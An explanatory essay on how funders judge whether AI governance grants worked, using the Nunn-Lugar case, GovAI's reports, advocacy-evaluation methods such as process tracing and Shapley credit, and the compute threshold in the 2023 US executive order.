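# Adopted policies as evidence that AI governance funding worked

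## Why funders count adopted policies

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. Think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups write many of the proposals in this field, and philanthropic foundations fund much of that work. The foundations want to know whether their grants do any good, but they cannot run a trial to find out. A charity that hands out malaria nets can give them to some villages and not others, then compare the number of deaths. Research, fellowships and advocacy on AI law have no such control group, because there is only one US federal government and nobody can observe what it would have done in 2023 without the think tanks.

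Nobody can collect trial evidence on AI governance funding, but funders can check whether a grantee's proposal appears in an executive order or a statute. If it does, that looks like a result, and both funders and their critics point to such cases. They therefore use policy uptake, the appearance of a proposed idea in an official text (anything from a draft bill to an enforced law), in place of trial evidence. A proposal counts as a funded idea if a philanthropic funder paid the people who developed or promoted it.

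### From a grant to a benefit

A cost-effectiveness estimate for a policy grant takes the benefit of the policy, multiplies it by the chance that the grant caused the policy, and divides by what the grant cost:

value per dollar = (benefit × chance that the grant caused it) ÷ cost

A grant's cost is usually easier to establish than its benefit. For malaria nets, a trial can measure the benefit by comparing villages that received nets with villages that didn't. For a law on AI, nobody can observe the benefit, which may be a catastrophe that never happens, or the chance of achieving it. Because the adopted text is the only result funders can see, they can easily overlook that the law may have passed without the grant's help, and that helping to pass it may not have done good.

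Luke Muehlhauser directs the AI governance programme at Coefficient Giving, the main funder discussed here, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he describes a hypothetical $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

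In the same example, replacing the 40% with certainty once the policy passes gives 100 units at $10,000 each. That is right only if the policy would have failed without the grant and is worth 100 units. If the 40% stays but 20 of the other 60 percentage points belong to an outcome in which the policy does harm, worth minus 100 units, the expected value falls to 20 units and each one costs $50,000.

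So every case of uptake raises four questions:

1. Adoption: did the idea enter an official text, and what sort of text was it? A bill that dies in committee and a statute with fines attached are very different achievements.
2. Credit: did the funding cause the policy? The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. Attribution is the work of finding out how far a given actor caused the adoption, and the credit share is the part of the policy's effect that an evaluator then assigns to one funder or group.
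3. Durability: how long does the policy stay in force, and does anyone apply it?
4. Sign: is the policy's total effect good (positive) or bad (negative)? An outcome in which advocacy or an adopted policy sets back the advocates' own aim is a backfire.

In the formula, credit is the chance that the grant caused the policy. The benefit depends partly on durability (whether the policy lasts) and sign (whether it helps or harms). Anyone can look up whether a policy was adopted and wait to see whether it lasts. Funders and critics disagree most about credit and sign, which have to be argued.

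As early as 2020, Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. Doubt about whether a goal would help or harm was often enough to push it below the funder's bar for benefit per dollar.

He nevertheless opens with a policy success that shows why adopted laws appeal to funders. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter helped to draft their bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Nunn later said the report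 had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

This case is very well documented for a funder. The policy was certainly adopted, the programme lasted for decades, and few people think that securing loose warheads was a mistake. It is less clear how much credit the report deserves. A footnote in Muehlhauser quotes a book by Carter and William Perry, who recall that when Carter briefed the two senators, they and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have sped up and improved a bill that was coming anyway, which would still be very valuable, but is a smaller claim than having caused the programme.

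### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. Its leaders Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that there were few obvious interventions in those years, so the organisation paid for academic research, new institutions and training for people who might work on the problem later. By 2020, according to Muehlhauser, its governance money went to research centres such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), to scholarships and career advice, and to bodies that train and advise officials, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center in Washington. The organisation also funded some advocacy. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of policy goals, because the funder's views on which goals would help were still changing.

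Five years later, the funder was willing to name bills. Berger and Oehlsen list California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal, among the policy work they find valuable, though they note that they have funded only some of the work on their list. They are sceptical of rules that would do little about worst-case risks, and they often find regulation of smaller harms too restrictive. The funder would therefore not count every new AI law as a success.

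These funders also deliberately support people who disagree with one another. One group they had supported found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. RAND, another grantee, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. This is a sensible way to fund research, but it complicates counting adopted policies, because a funder with grantees on several sides of a question is likely to find some grantee's idea in whatever text a government adopts.

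The sums are large for think tanks. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records that in April 2025 the funder recommended $11,510,081 over two years for the institute, a Washington-focused group that works on AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power and international agreements. The money was for general support, which pays for everything an organisation does. If one of the institute's ideas later becomes law, an evaluator has to judge how much of the $11.5 million to count as the cost in the formula.

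Muehlhauser accepted in 2020 that the programme might never fund anything as effective as the work behind the Nunn-Lugar Act. He called the approach "hits-based giving", in which most grants may achieve little and a few very large successes justify the rest. A funder that works this way needs to identify its successes correctly, because one law wrongly credited to a grant could make an entire portfolio look good.

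### Why lawmakers wanted a number

The compute threshold is the funded idea that is easiest to follow from research paper to law. It is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the computation used in training to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Training a large model takes so many operations that people write the totals in powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

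Lawmakers worried about the most dangerous models have to specify which models they mean, and "dangerous" is hard to define in a statute. They can use training computation as a proxy. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall in a regular way as training computation increases, along with data and model size. They call these relationships scaling laws. Heavy use of computation in training is therefore a fair sign of a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

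Every model requires computation to train. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards, which neither can do with a phrase like "advanced system". Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers.

Compute thresholds have serious drawbacks. Abilities do not grow as smoothly as errors shrink. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. *Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, after three years and four doublings, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 6 × 10^24,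 well below a 10^26 threshold. The paper therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and recommends pairing it with a way to update the number. A law that includes the number but no way to update it adopts only part of the proposal.

Laws also differ in which operations they count, so two laws with the same figure can set different thresholds. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

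A number in a legal text appeals to anyone tracking uptake because it is much easier to spot than a principle. A threshold for training compute appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, in the AI Act of 2024 and in California's SB 1047. Counting official texts that adopted the idea gives three successes, but President Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill, so only the AI Act is still in force.

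### What GovAI reports

GovAI began at Oxford University, became independent in 2021 and now has its main office in London. As of 2024, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI more money than any other funder and was about to commit enough to cover most of its expenses for two years. GovAI's annual reports show how a grantee presents its influence to the public and to donors. They mix citations, advice, job placements and rule changes, which deserve different weights.

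The citations are the most specific evidence. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), expert witnesses cited the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to the US House and Senate, and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety also cites it. GovAI's study of open-source models came up in the closing negotiations over the AI Act. This is decent evidence that people close to policymaking had access to the work. But a witness is not a legislator, and may cite a paper to support a view he already held. *Frontier AI Regulation* also has 24 authors, and GovAI claims only that "several" of its researchers took part, so any credit for the paper has to be shared among many people.

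Advice brings GovAI closer to decisions. In 2023 its staff wrote memos for British officials, sent comments on semiconductor export controls to the US Department of Commerce, and worked temporarily in the UK's technology department on secondment. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) adds secondments to the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, and three responses to requests for information from the US standards agency. The most substantial item is that Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

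Not all of the advice is about safety rules. The American work described in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is largely about promoting exports, measuring AI's effects on jobs and the cost of building data centres.

GovAI's three-month fellowships took 24 people in 2023 and 36 in 2024. For 2025, its report gives 74 in the director's letter and 81 in the body, but only 81 fits the 125% growth that GovAI reports. Former fellows have gone to organizations including the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and about 60% of alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after leaving. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%.

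The survey figure is weak evidence because respondents had to guess how their lives would have gone without a benefit they received. The 60% is more reliable as a measure of where people work, but GovAI had 9,700 applicants in 2024 for those 36 places. Anyone selected from that pool already had good prospects, and some would surely have ended up working in the same offices anyway.

GovAI's reports contain very little evidence of changed rules. GovAI writes that Lennart Heim, a researcher who was leaving for RAND, had "shaped AI policy in both the US and UK" through his work on computing power, but it names no rule. It also mentions its paper on identity checks for the customers of cloud computing companies, and calls such checks a measure "now being explored by the US government". The federal document it links to dates from January 2021, about two years before the earliest work in that report.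 The paper may well have helped officials extend the idea to AI, but the government was considering such checks before the paper appeared. Anderljung's role as a vice-chair for the Code of Practice is the strongest link to an actual rule, because vice-chairs help draft the code. The reports don't cover how different the code would have been under another vice-chair.

GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. In its accounts of its policy work over those years, it does not claim that any law would have failed or read differently without it. This restraint is to GovAI's credit, but donors who want to estimate the benefit of this roughly $22 million have to work out the last and hardest steps themselves.

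### Alexander's list

Supporters can be bolder than grantees in claiming successes. Scott Alexander published the blog post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on Astral Codex Ten in November 2023, after a bad year for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. His list of its achievements has 11 entries on AI. Some are technical, such as the development of RLHF, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Others concern companies: two seats on OpenAI's board, majority control of Anthropic, OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its resources to aligning future superintelligent systems, and AI companies' commitments to outside tests for dangerous behaviour. He also counts the founding of AI safety as a field, and a poll in which 70% of US voters wanted reducing extinction risk from AI to be a global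 priority.

The remaining three are about government. Alexander cites press reports of the movement's influence on AI legislation, its help in creating the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and its help with the Biden administration's actions on AI. He qualifies the last with "probably, I have no secret knowledge".

Alexander counts an achievement if effective altruists "either provided the funding or did the work", without considering whether it would have happened anyway. He is more careful elsewhere in the post. His sources credit campaigns with moving 800 million hens out of cages, but he claims only 400 million because some of the campaigning groups had no tie to the movement. For malaria, he can draw on an estimate of $5,000 per death prevented. He doesn't discount any of the AI entries for other people's contributions, or give a measured benefit for any of them. Alexander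 was writing a defence and called the list "very incomplete", so it would be unfair to judge it as an evaluation. But readers did take it as evidence that the movement's AI work had succeeded.

When Pablo (2023) shared Alexander's post, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter elifland objected that Alexander had made little attempt to compare the sizes of the AI achievements or to show that they were good on balance. People in AI safety disagreed about whether RLHF and Anthropic had helped, and the effect of the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive was unclear. elifland also calculated that saving 200,000 lives, Alexander's headline figure for global health, equals cutting the risk of human extinction by about 0.0025%, counting only people now alive, so a slight increase in AI risk could cancel everything else on Alexander's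 list. elifland still thought the movement had more likely than not done good, and later noted that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which addressed part of the criticism.

In another exchange on the forum, one reader judged that three of the list's 11 AI achievements amounted to effective altruists ending up in positions of power. A second reader replied that the right number was eight, which was every entry except the two technical ones and the opinion poll. This reader saw new institutes, promises of funding and some very preliminary legislation in the Biden administration's actions, but concluded that the main result so far was people in positions of power. The second reader said the same of the British taskforce, since no legislation had passed, and thought such a list mostly measured the power of a social movement and not its progress "towards making AI actually safer".

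The first reader still disagreed about several entries, arguing that people who found a field and persuade others to take it seriously have created something, whether or not they keep any influence. We can say that Marx founded communism, for example, without saying that he is powerful today. The second reader granted that they might mostly be arguing over words, but replied that for anyone who fears the movement could do harm in the way communism did, many of the AI entries belong in the column for concerns.

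## How evaluators test whether advocacy changed a policy

Foundations funded campaigns on health care, schools and the climate long before they funded AI policy, and a small profession developed to evaluate whether such campaigns work. *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) reports that in 2008 only 25% of 211 surveyed advocacy organisations had evaluated their advocacy, and 17% had ever worked with an outside evaluator.

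### Why credit is hard to assign

Laws usually pass after many organisations have pushed for them. The US health care reform of 2010 followed decades of work by academics, think tanks and grassroots groups, and advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, who had worked at a large foundation, discuss the reform and argue that no organisation ever produces such a success alone, though plenty will claim to have been decisive.

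Outside events also affect whether a policy passes. The campaign for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions used much the same methods as the health care campaign and had the backing of large companies and a former vice president, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Devlin-Foltz, Fagen and colleagues (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, give smaller examples, such as a scandal involving a bill's champion or new diabetes figures that put a stalled proposal in the headlines. An evaluator who studies only successful campaigns can easily credit strategy for a result that came from good timing.

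Officials know the most about why a clause is in a law, but they have reasons not to be fully truthful about it. A senator who wants to look independent may not mention the lobby group that drafted the text. Another official may credit a respected think tank to help justify a decision already made, or to be polite. Opponents of a bill can gain by exaggerating a funder's influence, because voters dislike laws that seem bought.

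Funders may also be drawn to causes that already have momentum. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in Washington, argues that groups decide how much to commit to an issue partly by its chance of success. If a foundation did the same, many of the proposals it backed could be adopted even if its grants made no difference.

### Judgment or method

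Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends more on trained judgment than on any general method. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from official documents, trusted insiders and people she knows are lying. They say foundation staff should stay close to the politics, read their grantees' work and find out which groups policymakers take seriously. In their view, staff should judge an organisation mainly by its ability to adapt, because a plan with neat interim goals is a poor guide to a process in which very little happens for years and then a great deal at once.

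They also want funders to bet on many groups and strategies, and to judge the whole portfolio of grants over as long a period as possible. This fits Muehlhauser's hits-based giving. Averaging over many grants reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a consistent error. If a funder claims full credit for every success but deserves only a third of it, the portfolio's total is three times too high however many grants it contains. The portfolio also has to include losses, such as the bills that the advocacy group Center for AI Policy failed to get enacted.

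In *A shield not a sword* (2023), an interview with the consultancy Firetail, the two authors said they had written their article to help people resist donors who demanded proof, before a campaign began, that it would work within a few years. Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and the gun pointed at a polluter. Advocates spin every day, and the chamber is almost always empty. Preparation matters because they need a bullet ready when their chance comes, but success depends mostly on luck. A group may get a bill passed through luck despite a terrible strategy, which is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

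Professional evaluators thought the 2011 article undersold their methods. In replies on the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s website, David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation can rarely establish precisely who caused a change, but said it can show advocates which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation pointed to new tools developed over a decade. Lisa Ranghelli described a series of reports, covering 13 states, that followed sets of organisations over five years and checked their part in policy changes with policymakers, other groups and the media. Jackson (2014) went further in *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, arguing from an evaluation of a business advocacy programme in Tanzania that advocacy is no harder to evaluate than other development work.

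Teles and Schmitt replied that one of the recommended tools listed 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts, from which evaluators could choose freely. They thought evaluators should admit that this choice was a matter of judgment. That is a fair criticism, but their own remedy has a weakness, because a programme officer who chose to fund a group and has spent years close to it is not a neutral judge of its influence, and outsiders cannot check an opinion that rests on private conversations. If evaluators write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, others can at least see where they disagree.

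### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method of this kind. The investigator works on a single case, much as a detective would, and asks what traces each possible explanation should have left. Punton and Welle (2015), in *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps*, a guide from the Centre for Development Impact, set out the procedure:

1. Write down the proposed chain of causes, with each link naming who did what. A link such as "training will lead to new policies" skips too much.
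2. For each link, decide what evidence it should have left, and what evidence a rival explanation should have left.
3. Collect the evidence, such as interviews, minutes, statistics and the dates of events.
4. Weigh each item by how far it favours the explanation over its rivals.
5. Judge the chain by its weakest link, since every link has to hold.

Weighing the evidence takes most of the skill. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. In an invented example, a foundation funds a think tank that proposes requiring AI developers to report serious accidents to a federal office. Congress later passes a law that includes this requirement, and the evaluator wants to know whether the think tank's work caused Congress to include it.

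A straw in the wind is evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. For example, if committee staff attended the think tank's briefing, it is a little more likely that the think tank influenced the policy. But staff go to many briefings, and the think tank could have persuaded them without one.

A hoop test checks something that must be true if the explanation is right. If the think tank's proposal led to the clause, staff must have heard of the proposal before they first drafted the clause. A draft that contains the clause but predates any contact with the think tank or its ideas would rule the explanation out. If the dates fit, the explanation remains possible, but so do many others.

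Smoking-gun evidence is very hard to explain unless the advocacy changed the policy. An example is an email in which a committee's lawyer tells a colleague that members had cut a reporting duty, then restored it because of a think tank's paper. Failing to find such an email is only weak evidence against influence, because most influence leaves no such record.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose the committee kept a complete and honest log of the reason for every change to the bill. Evaluators could conclude that the think tank's paper caused a change if the log gave it as the only reason, and could rule the paper out if the log gave some other reason instead. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive.

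In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer versions of the method that replace these sharp categories with probabilities. The table below gives an example with invented figures. The evaluator starts with a 50% belief that the think tank caused the clause, then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the think tank caused it and if it did not. For the email, the estimates are 20% and 1%, so finding it raises the belief to 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 95%.

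| Test | Chance of the evidence if the think tank caused the clause | Chance if it did not | Belief if the evaluator finds it | Belief if the evaluator does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Punton and Welle use the example of a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana. The campaign published a report disputing the national health insurance scheme's official membership figures, and the authority in charge at first dismissed it. Ghana's delegation later told an international meeting in Geneva that the report had prompted a revision of the figures. Punton and Welle count this statement as a smoking gun because officials rarely volunteer that a critic was right, but they warn that evaluators will seldom find evidence this clear.

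However, the statement shows only that the campaign changed how an agency counted its members, not that it secured free health care. Evidence about AI policy can be overread in the same way. If a statute repeats a think tank's paragraph word for word, the think tank very probably supplied the words, but Congress might have written a similar duty without them. Evaluators have to decide exactly which claim they are testing before they can say how strong the evidence is. Even then, as Punton and Welle concede, one researcher may see a smoking gun where another sees a straw in the wind.

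### Contribution analysis and preference attainment

In contribution analysis, the evaluator judges whether a group made a meaningful contribution to a policy, which is easier than showing that the policy would have failed without the group's work. The evaluator describes how the work was supposed to help, looks for evidence that it did, and considers what else may have influenced the policy. Devlin-Foltz and colleagues prefer this to attribution, partly because fights over credit can damage a coalition. Their example is an alliance of 14 Californian groups that promotes healthy eating and exercise. When the members campaign under the alliance's name, they can all say they contributed to a policy, even though no member can say it caused the policy.

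This is sensible advice for holding a coalition together, but it is less useful to a funder, because all 14 groups may have contributed to a law that would have passed with any 13 of them. Oxfam tries to be more exact. Its draft protocol for evaluating its policy work, *Process Tracing*, ends with a "contribution score" for each outcome, though the score summarises the evaluator's judgment and is not a probability. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne (2014) combined the two methods to evaluate how a teaching programme had affected girls' performance at school, and found the combination better than either method alone.

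To measure preference attainment, researchers record what each group wanted, compare it with what the government did, and score the match, without examining how the decision was made. They can do this for hundreds of policies, and they don't have to rely on anyone's account of their own influence. But a group scores well simply for wanting what was going to happen anyway. If a committee always intended to require annual audits of AI developers, a group that asked for annual audits gets full marks, even if nobody read its letters. If a committee intended to require no audits, and a group that wanted annual ones persuaded it to require one every three years, that group gets only partial marks, even though it changed the law.

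Across many cases, these scores can still show which kinds of groups tend to win, but they are unreliable for judging a single case. Policy uptake, as funders tend to use it, is a form of preference attainment that leaves out most of the failures.

### What predicts success in Washington

Baumgartner and colleagues applied this kind of scoring on a large scale and took care to include failures. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on, however obscure. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years from 1999 onwards and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 2,221 major participants, grouped those who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", and scored every participant on whether it got all, some or none of what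 it wanted.

Most attempts to change policy failed, with no change on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large. After four years, there had been 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones.

Resources did little to predict an organisation's success. Across measures such as lobbying budgets, campaign donations and membership, no correlation with success reached 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. Baumgartner and colleagues compared sides on the same issue and found that the side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. Sides that included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies did no better than others.

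The researchers did find that having more resources than the other side helped, but the two sides usually have fairly similar resources, because rich groups often work alongside poor ones and a well-funded push for change tends to provoke well-funded opposition. After allowing for other factors, they found that moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to opponents raised the challengers' chance of winning at least a modest change within two years from 17% to 32%. This effect had vanished after four years.

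The administration's position mattered far more. Defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers' chances fell from 24% to 6% when the administration defended the existing policy. A president is therefore the most useful ally that advocates can win in Washington. But the evaluator then has to ask whether the president would have acted without the advocacy, as with the compute threshold in the 2023 executive order.

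Other studies find more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 industries on more than 2,000 policy questions. Those positions helped predict what the government did. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gilens and Page measured what powerful groups wanted, while Baumgartner's team mostly measured what groups could spend. Gilens and Page's finding is also open to an objection that applies to all measures of preference attainment, which is that groups may have wanted policies that were coming anyway.

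*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, a later study of Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups lobbied against them. Lobbying did not seem to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. If that holds elsewhere, evaluators who look for influence only in the final votes will miss much of it, including the bills that lobbyists kept off the agenda.

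People who advise funders have tried to turn this literature into guidance. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Informational Lobbying Theory and Effectiveness*, gives 85% confidence to the claim that lobbying with information can change policy, and 70% to the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it. Another post there, *The Challenges with Measuring the Impact of Lobbying*, concludes that academics have mostly studied overall success rates, and that their work cannot yet show how much difference lobbying makes. That seems right for any particular grant. The research gives a rough idea of how often proposals succeed, but an evaluator still has to estimate how much the grant changed the odds.

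### Calculating the credit

That estimate needs two probabilities. Call the chance of adoption with the funding q1, and the chance without it q0. Once the policy has passed, the chance that the funding was needed is:

credit = (q1 − q0) ÷ q1

Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of passing with the grant (q1 = 0.50) and a 35% chance without it (q0 = 0.35). In 100 such situations, it would pass in 50 with the grant and in 35 without it. If the grant never causes the policy to fail, those 35 are all among the 50, and the grant makes the difference in the other 15. An evaluator who knows the policy passed knows this is one of the 50, so the funder should claim a 15 in 50, or 30%, chance that its grant was needed. Before the vote, the chance was 15%, because the policy might still have failed.

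The credit depends heavily on q0, the probability that the policy would have been adopted anyway, which nobody can observe. If q0 is 0.45, the credit falls to 0.10, and if it is 0.25, the credit rises to 0.50. An honest disagreement of ten percentage points about q0 can therefore affect the result more than everything else in the evaluation.

The formula also assumes that both probabilities describe the same proposal in the same circumstances. The pass rate of proposals that no foundation supported is therefore the wrong value for q0, because funders may have picked proposals that were already doing well. If funded proposals pass half the time and unfunded ones a tenth of the time, an evaluator who used those rates would calculate a credit of 0.80, even if the true figure were 0.30. The value of q0 must also account for what other funders would have done without the first one.

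Another assumption is that the funding never blocks a policy that would otherwise have passed. Suppose that in 5 of the 100 situations, the funder's involvement provokes opponents into killing such a policy. For the totals to remain 50 policies with the grant and 35 without it, the grant must have been needed in 20 of the 50 successes, a credit of 0.40. The net gain is still 15 policies, because the grant also blocked five. A funder that examines only its successes would therefore look more effective than one with the same totals whose grants never backfire.

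Finally, the formula treats adoption as all or nothing. Ash Carter's report on Soviet warheads may have improved and sped up a bill that was coming anyway, but the report would get almost no credit under a yes-or-no formula. The evaluator can partly fix this by defining the outcome more specifically, for example as passing a bill with a certain clause by a certain date.

The result is a sensible starting point for process tracing. Using the chances in the table, an evaluator who starts at 30% should move to about 90% after finding the committee lawyer's email, but drop only to about 26% after searching for it and finding nothing. Estimating what the grant was worth still requires figures for the policy's benefit and the cost.

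### When two groups share the credit

The formula handles one grant at a time, and it can give strange results when several groups help. For example, two groups might campaign for a bill that would certainly fail if neither did. If either group is enough to get the bill passed, removing one wouldn't change the outcome, so simple counterfactual credit gives each group nothing, although together they caused the law. If the bill needs both groups, removing either one would make it fail, so each gets 100% of the credit and the total is 200%.

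The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this. Each group's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the campaign, taken over every possible order of joining. If either group alone is enough to pass the bill, the first to join adds everything, and if the bill needs both, the second does. Each group comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 50% in both cases.

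| Situation | Simple counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either group alone is enough | 0% each, 0% in total | 50% each, 100% in total |
| The bill needs both groups | 100% each, 200% in total | 50% each, 100% in total |

Shapley values are useful for adding up the achievements of several funders without counting the same law twice, but they can mislead a funder that is deciding what to do next. If either of two groups could get a bill passed alone, and one will carry on regardless, funding the other makes no difference. If the bill needs both groups, withdrawing that funding loses the law. This difference matters most to the funder's decision, but each group's Shapley value is 50% in both cases.

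Each participant's share of the credit also depends on who counts as a participant. The issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied had about ten major participants per side, and around 40% of all participants were government officials. If a law needed all ten participants on the winning side, including four officials, an equal split would give each 10% of the credit. An evaluator who left out the officials would give each of the other six about 17%.

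## The compute threshold in the 2023 US executive order

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can use powers that Congress has granted but cannot create new ones, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. The order is long and covers civil rights, workers, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Its compute threshold takes up a few lines of section 4, on safety and security.

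### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president some power over private industry for the sake of national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Each company had to tell the government about:

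- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, which are the trained values of its parameters, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

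The Secretary had to define which models and clusters these duties covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mostly biological sequences such as DNA. They also applied to clusters in a single data centre, with very fast connections between machines, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* later recommended the same combination of a threshold and a way to change it.

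Section 4.2 did not require developers to get a licence, pass a test or delay a release. It did direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Section 4.4 covered synthetic DNA, which an attacker could use to build a dangerous virus. It directed the White House science office to create a framework encouraging DNA sellers to screen orders and customers, and it required agencies that fund biology to make their grantees buy from sellers who followed it.

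### Where the number came from

In the documents from 2023, the idea of tracking large-scale computing appears before the numerical threshold does. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, gave the Senate testimony *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) on 8 March. He suggested requirements for tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes and what people use it for, but gave no threshold.

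Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) followed on 17 April. Writing for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, he proposed that the government track advanced chips and require a licence both to assemble large clusters and to develop frontier models. He gave a threshold only for export controls on models, which he set at as much computation as $1 billion could buy at the time. He also wrote that none of the ideas were original to him and that experts had begun to draft the details of most of them. The list is good evidence of what the funder's AI governance director wanted in the spring of 2023, but not of who first had the ideas.

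Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked Congress to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models, and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a large training run. The committee's record of the hearing confirms that he also said the number aloud. The order Biden signed four months later was very close to this proposal.

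In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) named registration and reporting as one of three building blocks for regulating frontier models. This is the 24-author paper that GovAI counts among its successes. Its authors worked at GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and many other places, and they thank Muehlhauser for feedback. The paper mentions 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, but its main definition refers only to "some very large amount of computational resources", and the authors concede that it is too imprecise for a regulator to use. Authors often revise such papers after first posting them, so Matheny's dated testimony is firmer evidence of when the number was in circulation.

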